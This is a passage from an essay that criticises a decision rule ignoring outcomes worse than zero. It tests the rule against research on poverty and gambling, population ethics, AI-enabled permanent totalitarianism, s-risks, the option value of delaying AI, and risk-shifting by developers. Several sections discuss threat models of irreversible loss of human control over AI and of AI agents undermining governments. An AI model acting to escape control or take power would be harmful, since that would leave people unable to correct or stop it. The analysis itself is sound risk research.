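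Milder evidence points the same way. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on decisions in poverty, describes a study of Americans and Japanese who depended on a monthly payment. As payday approached and money ran short, they became more willing to take gambles on their lifetime income. A shortage lasting only days shouldn't affect that choice. Du Buisson de Courson suggests that running short puts people in a risk-taking frame of mind, which carries over to decisions it doesn't suit. Another study, of low-income Americans, found no difference between the days before and after payday, so the effect may not be general.

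Giving up can destroy value if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a woman is sure that her future is worth −10, but there is really a 30% chance that things improve and it is worth +50. Its expected value is then 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10 = +8, which she would lose by giving up. Goetz's formula doesn't allow for this mistake, because it replaces an outcome with zero only if the outcome really is negative. A real person has to decide before she knows the outcome, and she can't reverse a decision to give up. By staying, she can still benefit if her forecast was wrong. Goetz's argument requires people to give up in all of the bad futures and none of the good ones, and this uncertainty means that even an individual can't do that.

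### Do poor people gamble because they are desperate?

Goetz started from the popularity of lotteries in poor communities. According to figures cited by Du Buisson de Courson, in American states with lotteries the average adult in the poorest 1% of zip codes spends $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%.

Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein (2008), in *Subjective Relative Income and Lottery Ticket Purchases*, tried to make people feel poor in an experiment. They paid 79 people at the Greyhound bus station in Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey, and then asked about their income. Half of the participants chose from brackets that ran from less than $10,000 to more than $60,000. The other half chose from brackets that ran from less than $100,000 to more than $1 million, so nearly all of them fell in the lowest one. Everyone could then spend the $5 on scratch-off tickets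 at $1 each. The first group bought 0.67 tickets on average, and the second group bought 1.28. The difference was only marginally significant until the researchers controlled for how often people normally played.

In a second experiment, with 83 people, one group first answered questions about whether rich, middle-class or poor people were more likely to win a promotion, be elected mayor or win on a slot machine. This group bought an average of 1.31 lottery tickets, while a group that answered questions about Pittsburgh bought 0.54. Haisley and colleagues think the first set of questions reminded people that a lottery, unlike most of life, gives everyone the same chance.

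The experiments made nobody poorer, and nothing suggests that the people waiting for a bus thought their lives were worse than death. Feeling behind, or feeling that other contests are rigged, was enough to double their purchases. Goetz's explanation could still be true of some players, but the pattern he wanted to explain doesn't require it.

Blalock, Just and Simon (2004), in *Hitting the Jackpot or Hitting the Skids*, studied actual lottery sales in 39 states from 1990 to 2002. When a state's poverty rate rose by one percentage point, sales rose by about $2.30 per resident, or $230 per newly poor person if they accounted for the whole increase. To check whether poor people were just buying cheap entertainment, the researchers ran the same analysis on cinema tickets and found no relationship with poverty. They concluded that desperation drives the lottery purchases.

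Two details in Blalock and colleagues' data don't fit Goetz's version of desperation well. First, sales rose with the share of people between half the poverty line and the poverty line, while the share in extreme poverty had no clear effect. If lives with negative utility were the cause, the effect should be strongest among the very poorest, although Blalock and colleagues note that these people may have no money for tickets. Second, sales fell when unemployment rose. The figures cover whole states, so we can't tell from them who bought the tickets.

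The choice of game also fits Goetz's argument poorly. Weinbach and Paul (2008), in *Running the Numbers on Lotteries and the Poor*, found that lottery sales rise in the weeks when governments pay out benefits. The increase was in Pick 3 and Pick 4, not in Pick 5 and Pick 6, which have larger jackpots and worse odds. Someone making a last attempt to escape an unbearable life would want the larger jackpots.

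Bias explains some of the demand for lottery tickets. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) found that sales responded more to the expected value of the jackpot than to the ticket price, which suggests that people give small probabilities too much weight. In their national survey, lottery spending fell only modestly as income rose, and it was higher among people with poor numeracy and statistical reasoning. These weaknesses were less common at higher incomes, so part of the link between poverty and lottery spending may have nothing to do with desperation. Goetz's critics told him roughly the same thing in 2009.

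### The desperation threshold

*Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) gives a more careful version of the 2009 argument. It argues that the utility function for material resources is S-shaped because partly meeting a basic need isn't enough. Du Buisson de Courson gives the example of a landlord, who can evict a tenant for paying only 90% of the rent. Utility therefore drops steeply just below the amount that covers basic needs, then levels out at "rock bottom", where losing more makes little difference. People just above the drop should be very cautious, and people below it should take gambles that would otherwise be foolish.

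Rock bottom in this model differs from Goetz's zero. A person reaches rock bottom when she can no longer meet her needs, when a safety net catches her, or when she can default on her debts or run away. None of these involves dying, and her life may still be well worth living.

To test the model, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, used monthly surveys of 232 French and 240 British adults over a year. Each survey asked people to choose seven times between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed sum that rose from €100 to €700. The gamble is worth €400 on average, so anyone who chose it more than four times had turned down a better deal, such as a guaranteed €500. The researchers called these people risk takers, and anyone who refused every gamble a risk avoider.

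| Survey answers from | Risk takers | Risk avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6% | 17.4% |
| The lowest 5% by income compared with unavoidable costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| The lowest 5% by their own sense of security | 12% | 23.7% |

Both extremes were more common among people with the fewest resources, although the 8.4% was not reliably different from the rate in the rest of the sample. The model also predicts a V-shape, in which risk taking falls as resources shrink and then rises again at the bottom. De Courson and colleagues found a significant V only when they measured resources by people's own sense of security and fitted two straight lines. The turning point was very low, with about 4% of the answers below it. The measure based on income and costs showed no convincing V, and smooth curves fit the data no better than a straight line.

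In both of the poorest groups in the table, people who refused every gamble outnumbered the risk takers, by about two to one in one group and four to one in the other. This is evidence against the idea that the poor gamble because they have nothing to lose, although the gambles were hypothetical and the sample did not represent either country.

Laboratory results are clearer. Participants typically choose between a steady and a variable source of points, and earn money only if they reach a minimum. In the experiments Du Buisson de Courson reviews, people generally pick the steady source when it will get them to the minimum and switch to the variable one when it won't. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023) also let participants take points from one another. Those below the minimum stole more, so their attempts to reach it left others with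 fewer points. The stakes in these games are a small cash bonus.

### Hungry birds

The threshold model came out of research on animals. A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it can choose between a place that always yields 8 seeds and one that yields 4 or 12 with equal probability. If it needs 6 seeds, it should choose the first place, where it is sure to get enough. If it needs 10, it will starve at the first place but has an even chance of surviving at the second.

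Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported behaviour of this kind in 1980. They gave yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Birds getting enough food tended to take the fixed number, while birds running short preferred the variable one. The idea became very influential in the study of foraging. But in a 2013 review, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden doubted that the later experiments supported it.

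Even if the juncos did behave as the theory requires, they don't support Goetz's rule. Starving is the worst outcome for the bird, so it has no outcomes below the zero level to ignore. Total positive utility therefore equals expected utility, and both rules recommend the same gamble. Unlike the bird, which takes a risk to avoid death, Goetz's lottery player takes one because death offers an escape from something worse.

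### Gambling after a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is another explanation for why people in trouble take risks. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or are used to having. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, but each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. People also give too much weight to small probabilities, which partly explains why they buy lottery tickets.

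Suppose a loss of x dollars feels like −2√x. For a man who has lost $100, that is −20. If someone offers him double or nothing on a coin toss, he has an even chance of losing $200, which would feel like −28.3, or losing nothing. The average is −14.1, which is better than −20, so he takes the bet.

He might be a millionaire, because his gamble depends on having fallen below where he expected to be, which can happen at any level of wealth, whereas Goetz's player has to be below the point where life is worth living. Under prospect theory, losing $200 is also worse than losing $100, and a bad enough losing outcome would stop the man from gambling, but under Goetz's rule no losing outcome below zero can stop anyone.

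The evidence for prospect theory as an account of lottery sales is mixed. Based on the theory, Blalock and colleagues expected financial shocks to raise sales. Sales rose when people fell into poverty, but not with unemployment or lower average income. Du Buisson de Courson describes an experiment that varied whether participants needed more than the safe option could give them and, to test prospect theory, whether the options were described as gains or losses. Both affected participants' choices, but need had the larger effect.

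### Does anyone ignore how bad losing would be?

None of these studies tests what is distinctive about Goetz's rule. A test would need choices in which only the losing outcome changes, getting worse and worse below the point where the person would rather be dead. The bus passengers could lose no more than $5 they had just earned. The French and British gambles had no losing outcome, since the lower prize was nothing. The experimenters designed the laboratory games so that missing the minimum by one point had the same consequence as missing it by fifty, so participants who ignored the size of the shortfall had understood the rules correctly.

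Research on crime comes closer to testing this. Du Buisson de Courson reports that harsher sentences seem to have little effect on crime rates, while a higher probability of punishment clearly reduces crime. Someone following Goetz's rule would behave this way, because she ignores how bad a bad outcome is, but a higher chance of being caught lowers her chance of success. Du Buisson de Courson's explanation is that much crime comes from people who are already almost as badly off as they can be, so a heavier punishment is hardly worse for them than a lighter one. It may also be that people considering a theft don't know what the sentence is, or give little thought to the later years of a long one.

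Even if desperation does make some people ignore how bad things could get, that would justify their choices only if they would never have to bear the losses they ignored. The tenant who is short of her rent may be right to gamble the money she has, because she will be evicted whether she is short by $100 or by $300. Expected utility already recommends this, since her two losing outcomes are about equally bad. If one of them also meant that her children went hungry, it would be worse than the other, however desperate she was. Du Buisson de Courson describes a model of crime in which people do bear the loss they disregard. In the model, very severe punishment leaves people who were only temporarily desperate even worse off, and they then commit more crimes.

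## Can humanity leave a future that is worse than extinction?

Goetz extended his rule from a lottery player to the whole world, writing "We can apply similar logic". For the lottery player, death is a clear zero level, and the player has at least some ability to reach it. For the argument to work for humanity, some outcome must count as zero for everyone together, and people in a worse outcome must be able to reach it.

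### What counts as zero for humanity?

The clearest zero point for utility is a future with nobody in it at all. Human extinction is the more obvious candidate, since it is to humanity roughly what death is to a person, but an AI that killed every human might leave the other animals alone or create minds of its own. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the philosopher Mogensen counts every being that matters morally, so for him a world without humans could still be good or terrible. Goetz also distinguished human extinction from the extinction of all life, but he thought the latter definitely bad, not neutral.

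Goetz's justification for his rule excludes setting zero at the present state of the world, since giving up leads to death and not back to the present. He may still have meant that extinction is bad compared with today, but with zero at the present, his rule can favor a strategy with a 90% chance of extinction. Suppose a careful strategy is certain to leave things as they are, which is worth 30 more than extinction. A fast strategy has a 10% chance of a future worth 100 more than extinction, and a 90% chance of extinction. With zero at extinction, the careful strategy's total positive utility is 30 and the fast one's is 10, the same as their expected utilities. With zero at the present, the careful strategy scores 0 and the fast one scores 10% of 70, which is 7, because the rule counts extinction as no worse than the present.

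John Broome's work on the value of lives offers another candidate. Cullity, in *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book of that name, explains that Broome separates two levels of wellbeing. A person's own zero is the level at which it would be neither better nor worse for her to go on living. The neutral level is the lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person to the population makes the world neither better nor worse. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome explicitly denies that the two are the same. In Broome's theory the value of a population is

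(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + (w₃ − c) + …

where each w is one person's lifetime wellbeing and c is the neutral level.

Suppose c is 8, and an AI brings about a future of ten billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 5 each. That future is worth −30 billion, so it would have been better if none of these people had existed. But each of them has a life worth continuing, so none of them would want Goetz's exit. His rule still replaces the −30 billion with zero, even though the justification for doing so depends on people wanting the exit.

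One reason to set c above a person's own zero is to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If c is zero, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Mogensen applies this to a future that the economist Robin Hanson predicted, in which scanned copies of human minds do most of the work and many copies exist only for minutes or hours. Vast numbers of these short lives could add up to something wonderful if c is zero, but they look like a moral catastrophe if c is high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. So a follower of Goetz's rule might treat this future as a triumph or leave it out of the sum, depending on c, whose value is disputed in population ethics.

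In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome argues against the intuition of neutrality, the common view that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad over a wide range of wellbeing. If adding a woman leaves the world exactly as good as before whether her wellbeing is 10 or 1, then the two larger worlds are equally good. But the one in which she has 10 is plainly better, so at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral. We could say instead that worlds with different populations are hard to compare, so that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Broome replies that a "neutral" addition could then cancel out a clear harm to somebody else. He concludes that changes in population are generally good or bad, but that nobody can yet say which.

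This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Goetz's rule than for expected utility, because only his rule requires us to know where extinction lies on the scale before we can rank the strategies in the running example.

### Is extinction itself a great loss?

According to *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020), the most common argument that human extinction would be wrong is that an enormous number of people would otherwise have lived good and happy lives. On this argument, ending humanity would be what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the greatest of conceivable crimes". That fits well enough with putting extinction at zero, because extinction is so bad in that the +100 never happens, which both rules count as lost upside.

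Mogensen reports that other philosophers think humanity is valuable in itself and worth conserving, apart from the happiness of future people. Jeff McMahan has the stronger intuition that extinction is the worst of all practically possible outcomes. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) disagrees with part of the possible basis for this intuition. Roberts is "pretty sure" that morality is neutral about whether people produce an additional child. If McMahan's intuition is right, no practically possible future is worse than extinction. Total positive utility is then the same as expected utility, and giving up would only replace a bad outcome with the worst one.

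At the other extreme, David Benatar thinks it would be better if no more people came into existence. On that view, nearly every future in which people keep having children has a value below zero, so Goetz's rule scores nearly every strategy at zero and can't be used to choose between them. The rule gives distinctive guidance only on views between these two, where some futures are better than extinction and others are worse.

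### Lasting totalitarian rule

Goetz suggested that a totalitarian regime that uses AI to stay in power could be worse than extinction. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, but most people who lived under them still wanted to live. A new regime would be worse than extinction only if it were crueller than those governments, or if the neutral level of wellbeing were well above that of a life just worth continuing.

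If the regime lasts, small differences in how well people live under it add up to very large differences in total utility. If the average life is slightly better than no life at all, a thousand years of such lives add up to a large positive number, and Goetz's rule would count the regime as a success. If the average life is slightly worse, the total is a large negative number, which the rule leaves out.

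In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He argued in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that a totalitarian state survives only if each leader's successor keeps the system going. But as long as free countries exist, the state must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore feared any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and any movement towards world government.

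Advanced AI could help a regime stay in power. No regime can be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The paper also describes AI searching vast amounts of data for dissenters, and argues that a global government with no competitors could last for an extremely long time. People in the field call this lock-in, a state of the world that those living in it can no longer change.

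Repression doesn't require advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that enable authoritarian practices, such as centralised data and weak oversight, were not necessarily tied to accurate or advanced systems and did not correspond closely to regime type. This is good evidence that AI can help a government control people, but much weaker evidence that AI could make that control permanent.

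Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says a regime would first have to dominate a substantial fraction of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed this among the weakest points of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

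*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. A government can't threaten software into confessing the way it can threaten a person, and autonomous AI agents might break its laws or work to undermine it. The government would also face more redundant and disaffected citizens.

This reply assumes that AI will be hard to control, whereas Goetz's fear requires an AI that does exactly what its tyrannical makers designed it to do. If control is hard, the tyranny is less likely to last. But a well-meaning team in a hurry would also struggle to control its AI, which makes the fast strategy more dangerous.

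### Suffering on a vast scale

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Discussion of s-risks is mostly about digital minds, because software can run in enormous numbers. Mogensen notes that such minds might be easy to copy and might have feelings unlike those of any animal, so they could make the future extremely good or extremely bad. They could suffer even if their owners weren't cruel. People treat farmed animals abysmally because they view the animals as tools, and they might view digital minds the same way.

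Writers with suffering-focused values, who prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, have given reasons to expect futures worse than extinction. One is that a very good future requires many things at once, including health, freedom and company, while a single bad enough failure could ruin it. Some also worry about an AI that is nearly aligned with human values. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people might kill everyone quickly, while one that almost shared our values might keep people alive but get something important wrong.

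The main reply is that people try to bring about very good futures, while hardly anyone wants a future full of torment, so things would have to go wrong in quite specific ways to produce one. Even if suffering is easier to produce than a good life, the worst possible future isn't necessarily further from zero than the best one. I think both sides have only rough considerations.

We can express the disagreement about values as a weight on the downside. If the numbers in the running example measured only happiness and suffering, someone who gave suffering ten times the weight of happiness would value the careful strategy at 2 − 98 = −96 and the fast one at 20 − 800 = −780. Goetz's rule gives the downside no weight, the opposite extreme from the strictest suffering-focused views, which count only suffering.

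Even a small chance of such a future can decide the question for someone who weighs good and bad outcomes equally. If every failure of the fast strategy were extinction instead of −100, its expected utility would be 20, and both rules would favour it. If some failures were worth −1,000 and the rest were extinction, expected utility would favour the careful strategy once the −1,000 outcomes made up about 3.5% of the fast strategy's failures, which is a chance of less than 3% overall. Nobody can estimate the probability of an s-risk that precisely, but Goetz's rule favours the fast strategy whatever that probability is.

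### Can everyone leave?

People usually escape an ordinary bad government by moving abroad. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects to world government partly because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" against it. Goetz meant a more drastic escape, but a regime or an AI that controlled the world might be able to prevent that too. A digital mind could not escape at all unless it controlled the hardware it ran on.

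Even where individuals can end their own lives, doing so doesn't relieve anyone else's suffering. If ten people have lives worth −10 each and three of them end their lives, the remaining seven still total −70. Young children and animals can't make the decision, and many adults in a terrible world would stay alive for the sake of someone else.

The outcome would count as zero only if everybody were gone. The rulers presumably enjoy their lives, and some of their subjects may too. No institution could choose extinction for all of them, and killing people who want to live would be a further atrocity rather than a way of giving up.

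The exit is least reliable in the outcome Goetz feared, because a regime designed for total control has a reason to stop people from escaping it. No exit is needed if humanity goes extinct, and an AI that is indifferent to people has no particular reason to keep them alive.

This can also count against the careful strategy, because Goetz expected caution to end in totalitarianism. In the running example, a failure of the careful strategy is worth only −10. If that failure is instead an inescapable tyranny worth −100, as bad as a failure of the fast strategy, the careful strategy's expected utility falls to 2 − 98 = −96, well below the fast strategy's −60. The fast strategy has the higher expected utility once the tyranny is worse than about −63. So if caution nearly always leads to a regime that terrible, expected utility already supports haste. Goetz left out this argument, the strongest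 part of his case, by ignoring everything below zero.

### Waiting as a way out

The only dependable way for people to avoid a disaster with their own AI is not to build it. They have to make that choice beforehand, because building it may be irreversible, whereas a society that waits can still build it later.

The economic theory of choices like this began in 1974 with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it using a forest that people can keep or clear for farming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farming the land is worth 50 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 30 in the first period. In the second, it has a 40% chance of being worth 120, perhaps because scientists find something valuable in it, and a 60% chance of being worth 10.

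Clearing the forest now is worth 50 + 50 = 100. Keeping it permanently is worth 30 + 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 10 = 84, so an ordinary comparison favours clearing it. But suppose people will know the forest's true value by the start of the second period. They can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 120 and clear it if it is worth 10. That plan is worth 30 + 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 50 = 108, which is better than clearing it now.

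*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines the quasi-option value as the value of waiting when you expect to learn, minus the value of waiting when you don't. Someone who waits without learning anything does best to keep the forest, for a total of 84, so the quasi-option value is 108 − 84 = 24. Waiting without learning is worth 16 less than clearing the forest now, but the 24 outweighs that loss and leaves a net gain of 8. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for this net gain. The calculation does not assume a dislike of risk.

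The same reasoning applies to AI. Building the machine now, as in the fast strategy of the running example, has a 20% chance of +100 and an expected utility of −60. Suppose that life without the machine is worth +10 and that waiting will reveal whether the machine would be safe. Waiting and building it only if it is safe has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28.

If life without the machine were worth zero, waiting would be worth 20, which is also the total positive utility of building the machine now. The two values match because max(U, 0) is the payoff of someone who finds out what the outcome would be and can still decline it. Goetz gives that payoff to a team that finds out only after building the machine.

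### When waiting closes options

The calculation so far assumes that people will still have the choice later. Suppose there is a probability h that someone imposes a permanent regime worth −10 while everyone else is waiting. Expected utility still favours waiting, however large h is, because −10 is better than −60. Under Goetz's rule, building now scores 20 and waiting scores 28 × (1 − h), so waiting is better only if h is below about 29%. If life without the machine is worth zero, waiting scores 20 × (1 − h), and any risk of losing the choice makes building now better. His rule counts the disaster as zero, so it gives no credit for learning how to avoid one.

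The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the planet keeps warming while people wait, and that may be irreversible too. The OECD also notes that people gain nothing by waiting if it can't resolve their ignorance.

We don't know how much people would learn about AI safety by waiting. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that faces a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, if it develops at full speed. Competition from a rival limits its delay to about 12 months. In Gan's plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI along the same path it would have taken without the delay. Computing power quadruples in a year, so after a year's delay the same development work needs an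 eighth of the company's computers instead of half, leaving more for safety research.

In this scenario the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the plan within its limits on danger and delay. But no plan can stay within both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Existing models also stay in use during a pause, so some danger continues.

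How people enforce a delay also matters. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. Caplan warned that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could lead to totalitarianism. A delay that required such a government might remove the choice it was meant to protect, whereas one that spread power more widely would leave a totalitarian regime with outside rivals.

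Waiting also closes options for people who will die before it ends. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of existing people. In a note introducing the paper, he adds that he has left out the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

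Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the AI is capable enough, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. By then its developers would have an actual system to study, so they might learn more in a month than in a year of earlier work. The plan works only if they can still switch the system off.

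## Who bears the outcomes that the rule leaves out?

A person who can't avoid a bad outcome may still be able to pass the loss to someone else, as shareholders do when a company goes bankrupt. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they invested, but they don't have to pay the company's debts. If the company fails owing more than it owns, its creditors bear the rest of the loss. Shareholders who ignore losses beyond their investment are therefore calculating their own interests correctly, even though those losses are real.

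### Betting with the creditors' money

Suppose a company owes $100 million at the end of the year and has only $90 million. If its managers do nothing, the creditors get the $90 million and the shareholders get nothing. The managers could instead put the money into a project with a 20% chance of turning it into $200 million and an 80% chance of leaving $30 million.

| $ millions | Company | Shareholders | Creditors |
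|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Project succeeds (20%) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Project fails (80%) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Average with the project | 64 | 20 | 44 |

The project loses $26 million on average, but the shareholders still want it because they gain $20 million while the creditors lose $46 million. The shareholders would want it just as much if failure left the company with nothing.

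If a company ends up with value V and owes debt D, its shareholders get max(V − D, 0) and its creditors get the smaller of V and D. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje 2015) explains that the economist Robert Merton's 1974 model treats a company's shares as a call option on its value, with the debt as the fixed price, so the shares work like Goetz's exit. But the two payoffs always add up to V, so the creditors' sum includes whatever the shareholders' sum leaves out, whereas Goetz's rule has no second sum for the outcomes it leaves out.

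Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this temptation in 1976. Economists call it risk-shifting, or "gambling for resurrection" when a failing institution bets on a win big enough to save it.

### Do failing institutions gamble?

The best-known case is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loans took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages earned the same. By the end of 1982, 415 savings and loans were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the US bank-deposit insurer. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion, so regulators let many stay open.

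The owners of an insolvent savings and loan had little left to lose. Its depositors had no reason to watch what it did with their money, because federal insurance covered each account up to $100,000. Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis* describes insolvent institutions offering ever higher interest rates to attract deposits, then investing in increasingly risky projects in a "go for broke" strategy. In 1987 the insurance fund found it cheaper to burn some unfinished Texas condominiums than to try to sell them. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid as much as $124 billion.

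Some of that cost had other causes. Congress and the regulators had loosened the rules, some owners committed fraud, and property markets in the Southwest collapsed. But the incentive to gamble was strong, and many institutions behaved as the theory predicts.

Gilje found the opposite in 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. These companies can drill exploratory wells, 26% of which failed, or development wells in proven fields, of which only 4% failed. A big discovery can change a company's fortunes within months, so exploration is an obvious gamble for a company close to bankruptcy. Yet companies with the most debt put a smaller share of their spending into exploration. Falling oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008 gave Gilje a better test, because they raised some companies' estimated chance of default from 3% to 44%. Those companies cut back on exploration compared with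 similar companies that the price falls had hurt less.

The cuts were largest among companies with bank loans, debts due soon, or strict financial conditions in their loan agreements. Companies that hope to borrow again also have a reputation to protect, as Jensen and Meckling recognised.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) helps to reconcile these findings. Its evidence comes from industrial companies after hurricanes, which can push a company towards bankruptcy through no choice of its managers. Moderately distressed companies responded by closing safer divisions with good prospects, which left them with a riskier business. The most distressed companies did not. Many of them had already broken the conditions of their loans, which lets creditors restrict what managers do. Among the moderately distressed, companies took more risk after a hurricane if they had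 kept to their loan conditions and less if they had broken them.

A chooser whose losses fall on others doesn't always gamble. Much depends on whether those others can foresee the gamble and stop it. Creditors also chose to lend, and charged interest for the risk.

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), George Downs and David Rocke applied the same idea outside finance, to political leaders at war. A leader who expects to lose office after any defeat, large or small, has a personal reason to keep fighting a war that is going badly, because only victory would save the leader's position. Soldiers and civilians bear the extra deaths. Their argument is a mathematical model, so it shows why a leader might do this but not how often leaders do.

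### What can an AI developer lose?

An AI company's creditors can protect themselves in their loan agreements, but most of the people its systems could harm have no agreement with it. The usual legal remedy is to let victims sue, which works badly if the company can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes for the harm it causes. Such a party has too little reason to be careful.

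Suppose a company would make $3 billion by releasing a model that has a 10% chance of doing $100 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release has an expected value of −$7 billion overall. But if the company has only $20 billion in assets, including the profit, it can pay no more than that. Its expected payment is then $2 billion, which leaves it an expected gain of $1 billion. It would hold back only if it had more than $30 billion to lose.

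A safeguard that cost $1.5 billion and halved the chance of the accident would prevent $5 billion of expected damage. It would reduce the company's expected payment by only about $1 billion, so a company that considered only its own money would not install it. Goetz's rule also rejected the engineer's safeguard in the running example.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether AI companies could pay a liability of $20 billion, about the most that insurers might cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many AI startups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected inability to pay to be the AI industry's main problem, but came to think that other things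 distort its decisions more, including the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that costs one company money and benefits its rivals.

That conclusion concerns disasters small enough for insurers to cover. Trout says that extinction is plainly uninsurable, and no company could pay for it. No one would be left to sue or to compensate. Under a permanent tyranny, victims could not expect much from the courts either. Liability is therefore least effective in the futures that concerned Goetz.

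### "Gambling with our lives"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, rather than fake, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

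Neither company replied immediately to the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

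*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Amodei also published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development, with more outside observers.

None of these people proposed counting extinction as zero. Under the timing argument from the SL4 exchange, someone can put the danger at 10%, give it full weight and still keep building because the alternative looks worse. Coxon's charge is about whose lives are at stake and who gets to decide.

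One reply to the charge is that developers and their families would die too. This differs from the case of the bankrupt company, whose shareholders escape the losses that fall on its creditors. A developer who expects to die with everyone else has a strong reason to avoid extinction.

But equal losses don't lead to the same choice if the gains are unequal. Suppose each person would lose 100 units of utility in a catastrophe. Success would give an ordinary person 10 units and the head of the successful company 50, counting the money, the power and a place in history. Under expected utility, the gamble is good for the ordinary person only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%, but it is good for the head of the company up to about 33%. Between those figures, an honest, well-informed executive who counted the whole downside could still accept a gamble that most people had good reason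 to refuse.

The reply is weakest against someone who agrees with Goetz. A developer who believes waiting will lead to a life worse than death has nothing to lose by dying, so the fear of death gives no reason to wait.

Some disasters would also spare the people who caused them. Franzen, a journalist, thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. If that is the main danger, those who control the AI may be safe or even benefit. The company's leaders would then have quite different interests from the people living under the regime those leaders helped create.

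A better reply is that the gains would be shared widely too. If an AI system helps to cure a disease, patients get most of the benefit and the developer gets only what it can charge. In the $100 billion example, the release was worth −$7 billion overall. If it also gave customers $8 billion in benefits that the company could not collect, it would be worth +$1 billion, and the company would be right to go ahead. A company that keeps only a small part of the gains could even be too cautious.

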